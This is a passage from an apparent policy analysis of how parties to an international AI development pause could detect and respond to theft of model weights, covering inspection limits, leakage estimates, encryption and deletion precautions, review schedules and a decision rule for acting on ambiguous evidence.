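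Most of the tools that engineers are building to police a pause would not settle these doubts. Amodo, which builds hardware for this purpose, gives three examples of claims that such tools might prove in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*: that certain chips are running models and not training them, that the model on those chips has passed agreed tests, and that a training run is following agreed code and data. Inspectors can connect their instruments to the known machines these claims cover, but proving that nobody has stolen the model would mean showing that no other machine in the world holds a stolen copy.

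Scher and colleagues concede that it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. Baker and colleagues warn that some checks would miss large AI systems that nobody offers to the public, such as those behind cyberattacks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that the most promising way to monitor every use of a model is to keep its weights in a few monitored places, secure even against the developer's own staff. But this covers every use only if no copy already exists elsewhere, which is what the parties want to find out.

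Detecting theft also requires much more precision. Suppose inspectors pick 300 of a model's answers at random over a year, rerun them and find nothing wrong. They can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the answers break the rules. That would be reassuring about most kinds of misuse, but if the service sends out a terabyte a day, 1% of a year's output is 3.65 terabytes, almost enough for two copies of the two-terabyte model. To be equally confident that not even one copy compressed to 20 gigabytes had leaked, they would need about 55,000 clean checks a year, or 150 a day. Inspectors could probably manage this, but the checks would only detect weights hidden in the model's answers, not weights taken out some other way.

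### What inspectors might take with them

The parties would learn more by examining the laboratory's security directly. To judge whether a theft could have gone unnoticed, inspectors would want to know where the weights are, which routes the monitors watch, how long the laboratory keeps its logs, and who can open the vault, all of which would also help a spy plan a theft.

In *Proving the Negative*, an essay for War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) argues that each gain in assurance can worsen another problem. A country that fears espionage restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter proof. Stricter proof requires more intrusive inspections, which increase the fear of espionage. Better AI can speed up the cycle, because an analyst could use it to work out a laboratory's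 research schedule from harmless-looking records of chip use, including old records that nobody could interpret when inspectors collected them.

Daley was writing about checks on training runs, where inspectors might learn how a laboratory works or how much computing power a country can mobilize. Revealing sensitive information is a worse problem in checks on theft, because anything an inspector learns about the defences can directly help a thief.

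Scher and colleagues propose several compromises. Sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. A country would have 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site, and both it and the country requesting the inspection would have to approve the team. However, the agreement's executive council would have to approve each inspection by consensus. At first its only members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. The agreement's technical body would also have to give both governments all information relevant to compliance. If its work included the laboratories' security, it might have to tell each government about weaknesses in the other's defences.

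Some of the conflict between inspection and secrecy is avoidable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors see fewer unrelated secrets. Inspectors could also put their own computer in a sealed room at the data centre, where it would rerun samples of the model's work and send out only a signed pass or fail. But the computer would need the weights to do this, so a rival's machine would hold another copy of the model, and the security of that copy would depend on the room staying sealed. Daley wants inspected countries to be able to check exactly what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, but admits that nobody knows whether this can work against a hostile state.

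For theft, the parties might settle for learning only how many staged thefts the laboratory detected. A score of 17 out of 20 would reveal little about its defences, but a score of 5 would encourage thieves to target it.

### Plan A's estimates

Plan A considers three levels of openness for AI research during its proposed slowdown, and one author roughly estimated what each would leak.

| Option | Who can see the research | Weights defended | Total progress leaked to covert projects | Safety-relevant information available outside |
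|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost anyone, apart from the weights and some data | 90% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors in a closed site, who send out redacted reports | 99% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who cannot leave the site and send out almost nothing | 99.9% | 7% | 0% |

The authors calculate the leaked totals by assuming that half of AI progress comes from algorithms and data, and half from training compute. A thief who steals the weights gets the benefit of that compute. Under total research transparency, the authors expect about 67% of the algorithms to leak, and the loss of weights is listed in the table as 10%, so the leaked total is the average of the two, about 38%.

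This average hides the most important risk. If the 10% is the chance that somebody steals the best model, a covert project would end up with about 34% of the progress without a theft and about 84% with one. Under algorithmic security, those figures would be 7% and 57%. So even in the most secretive option, an unnoticed theft of weights would give away more than half of the progress, although the estimated chance of one is only 0.1%.

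The authors nevertheless recommend the most open option, because they are more worried about bad regulation than about covert projects. They want outside scientists to be able to check whether a new model is safe to build. Research centres would send out no more than about one megabyte of data per second, all of which would go into a public database. At that rate, two terabytes could leave in 23 days and a thousand terabytes in 32 years, so the limit would protect only models far larger than two terabytes. The database would help in either case, since a thief would have to hide the weights in traffic that anyone could examine, even years later.

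### Precautions for a theft that may already have happened

The owner of stolen model weights cannot disable them the way a company can reset a stolen password. The thief can run the copy for as long as they have chips, whatever the owner does to the original. Most precautions therefore help only before a theft, and the parties need some that also help after one.

Keeping fewer copies of the weights is the simplest precaution. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of losing at least one over five years is 39% with ten copies and 10% with two. But with only two copies, a fire and a failed disk could destroy the model. Having fewer copies also makes research across several sites harder. Thiergart and colleagues would confine each secure enclave to a single building, and warn that this might make it infeasible to train a model across several locations.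 This restriction would hamper a slowdown like Plan A much more than a complete stop. Keeping fewer copies cannot recover one that has already been stolen, but it does leave investigators fewer places to search.

A laboratory can also switch the model off and store it in a vault, so that a thief has to get into the building or recruit someone who can. But then safety researchers can't study the model, and nobody can use it to find software flaws that need repairing. Offline storage doesn't undo an earlier theft, though it keeps the thief from coming back for a newer version. It also takes preparation. The task force behind the draft SL5 standard wants laboratories to be able to move to that level of security within six months of deciding to, but the buildings and special chips have to be planned years ahead.

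Encryption makes the stored file unreadable without a key, and the owner can divide the key among several holders. Suppose there are five holders and any three can open the file. If a thief has a 5% chance of obtaining each piece, the chance of getting at least three is about 0.1%. Requiring all five pieces would make theft almost impossible, but if each holder also has a 5% chance of losing their piece, there would be a 23% chance that nobody could ever open the file again. One of the holders could be a rival government. If opening the file always required that government's piece, the government would know that nobody had secretly restarted the model from that file.

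A split key protects the model only in storage, since the chips have to decrypt the weights to run it. Unusually, it can also help after a theft. If the thief took the encrypted file but not the key, the owner can encrypt the model again under a new key, then make the stolen file useless by destroying every piece of the old one. Changing the key without destroying the old one is not enough, because the old key would still open the stolen file. This doesn't help if the thief took readable weights before the owner encrypted them.

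Deleting the most dangerous weights removes the target. At a theft rate of 5% a year, deleting a model after one year of a ten-year pause would reduce the total chance of theft from 39% to 5%. Amodo lists proof of secure erasure among the technologies an agreement might need. One way to prove erasure is to make a machine fill its whole memory with random data and then return the data correctly, which leaves no room for the old file. This works for one machine at a time, so the owner still has to know where every copy is.

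Deleting the weights destroys an investment of perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars and ends all safety research on the model. If someone has already stolen a copy, the thief then has the only one, and nobody else can study what it can do. Several tests for recognizing a stolen model also need the original weights, so the owner would find it harder to prove the theft if the copy turned up. Deletion makes most sense early in a pause, for a model that nobody needs to study, and after the owner has saved the details of any watermark.

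Scher and colleagues would rather stop before anyone trains a model that can do catastrophic harm merely by running. Once such a model exists, they argue, governments have to control how people use chips for existing models as well as for training. An earlier pause leaves less worth stealing, but governments would have to act before they had seen the danger.

Unlike these precautions, chip controls restrict a thief whether or not anyone knows about the theft. Astral Codex Ten explains that under Plan A the two governments would move almost all the chips they find into licensed data centres open to each other's auditors. Under the draft treaty, operators would have to switch off any AI chips that inspectors could not adequately monitor. Lawful users would face delays and lose computing power as a result. As explained earlier, such controls are much better at stopping a thief from training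 a successor than at stopping one from running a few copies of the stolen model.

### A date in the calendar

The parties can also limit how long they rely on a pause that may have failed. They could agree in advance on the highest acceptable probability of a hidden theft and hold a review before the estimate reaches it. The table shows how soon the estimate would reach each limit if no theft is detected and nobody does a new assessment. It uses the earlier calculation, which assumes that half of thefts are detectable and that those take a year on average to discover.

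| Theft rate per year | 5% limit | 10% limit | 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 years | 19 years | 40 years |
| 5% | 16 months | 3 years | 7 years |
| 20% | 3 months | 7 months | 17 months |

In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues schedule a review conference every three years. That interval would suit a 10% limit if the theft rate were 5%, but would be much too long if the rate were 20%.

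Reaching the limit could oblige every developer to order a thorough compromise assessment, rather than automatically end the pause. A clean result might bring the estimate back down. If it stayed too high, the members would have to decide openly whether to continue. This is useful even when a copy has already been stolen, because the members would have to reconsider the pause even if nobody had discovered the theft. However, every review also gives unhappy members a convenient occasion to leave.

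The limit would also be a political choice. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and each number reflected how much doubt that government would accept rather than a technical calculation. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

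Each party will argue for the theft rate that suits it, perhaps 20% if it wants to leave the pause and 1% if it wants to stay. It would help to agree on inputs such as this rate before the pause begins and to change them only in response to new evidence, such as the results of staged thefts. For such disputes, Daley recommends tests with agreed assumptions about the attacker, independent replication and published ranges of uncertainty. A panel that both sides trust could examine any details that are too sensitive to publish.

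### Deciding on ambiguous evidence

Suppose assessors find the remains of a backdoor near the weights but can't tell whether anyone copied them. Under the draft treaty, a party can raise a concern with another, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that fails, the executive council can call for an inspection or sanctions. Scher and colleagues adapted this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for a reply.

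The short deadline suits a question about a suspicious data centre but not a suspected theft, since Google needed three weeks to find Ding's main uploads even with complete records. The procedure also requires a party to accuse, and the victim may not know who the thief is. One critic of the AI Futures Project says Plan A has a larger gap because it gives governments no procedure for settling disagreements short of destroying the computing hardware.

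The parties would have four main options, which they could partly combine.

| Response | If a thief has the model | If nobody has it | Can the parties undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue as before | The thief carries on undisturbed | The pause works as intended | Yes |
| Investigate jointly | They may find the thief, or at least the way in | They lose some months and reveal some secrets | Partly, since inspectors remember what they saw |
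| Tighten chip controls | The thief's work slows down | Lawful users lose some computing | Yes |
| Resume development | They may keep ahead of the thief, but they also restart the race | They have given up a working pause | Hardly |

Let *p* be the probability that a copy is gone, *A* the harm of abandoning a working pause, and *C* the harm of continuing one that has failed. Resuming is the better choice only if *p* × *C* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *A*, which means

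*p* > *A* / (*A* + *C*).

If wrongly continuing the pause and wrongly abandoning it are equally bad, the parties should resume development once a theft is more likely than not. If wrongly abandoning the pause is four times as bad, they should wait until they are 80% sure of a theft. In the earlier example, the probability of theft after five years without an alarm was 14%, so resuming would make sense only if wrongly continuing the pause were more than six times as bad as wrongly abandoning it. Finding a backdoor raised the probability to 63%, and the parties should then resume unless wrongly abandoning the pause is at least 1.7 times as bad as wrongly continuing it.

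Governments could agree on *p* and still disagree about what to do. *C* is large for a government that mainly fears falling behind a rival, because every month of waiting helps the thief. A government that fears superintelligence from any source may prefer a single slow covert project to an open race. If so, it would put *C* at zero or below, so no evidence of theft would justify resuming. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to face this choice between the risk of a covert project and the risk of building superintelligence themselves.

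Wrongly abandoning a pause is probably the harder mistake to correct. Laboratories would start training new models, and members would struggle to trust one another again. If companies had kept building data centres during the pause, as Plan A allows, the new race would also be faster than the old one. One Plan A author thinks the deal breaking down would be only slightly less bad than being overtaken by a covert project.

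Waiting can carry little risk by comparison. If a covert project needs ten years to build a dangerous successor, a three-month investigation gives it 2.5% of that time. This is a good argument for investigating jointly and tightening chip controls before anyone considers resuming development. The argument is weaker if the stolen model can do most of the research itself. If that shortened the project to two years, three months would be an eighth of the time needed, and the members would not know which timeline they faced.

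### Short pauses and long ones

A short pause gives thieves fewer chances to steal a model, and the members lose less if the pause has already failed. Once development resumes, newer models also start to make a stolen model obsolete.

Chip controls may also weaken over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year as algorithms improve. At that rate, it would fall 243-fold in five years, and a training run that now takes a site with 1,000 H100s eight years would take 12 days. This is partly why they propose restricting AI research. A covert project could ignore the restriction, but it would have far fewer people and chips for finding improvements.

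A pause may need to be long because making superintelligence safe may take a long time. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the danger substantially but might not be enough, because nobody knows how hard the problem is. They would prepare for a long halt and shorten it if the problem proves easier. They would also want years of success in solving safety problems before lifting the restrictions. Ending the pause too soon would leave the original danger in place even if nobody had stolen a model.

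One of Plan A's authors argues that length is a poor measure of what a pause achieves. That author puts the chance of a great future at 95% after ten years of well-managed slowdown, 50% after ten years of crude limits on computing, and 20% with no slowdown. These are personal guesses, but the reasoning is plausible. Five years with good models for researchers to study could be worth more than ten years without them. That is a reason to be careful about deleting models or locking them away, even though both make theft less likely.

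The parties could agree on a short pause that they can renew. Much then depends on what happens if they can't agree at a review. If the pause lapses unless everyone votes to renew it, and each vote has a 10% chance of failing, the pause has a 35% chance of getting through ten yearly votes. With votes every three years, it has a 73% chance of getting through the three votes in the first nine years. If the pause instead continues unless everyone votes to end it, it is much more likely to last, but a single member, possibly the one with the stolen copy, could keep it going after the others had concluded that it had failed.
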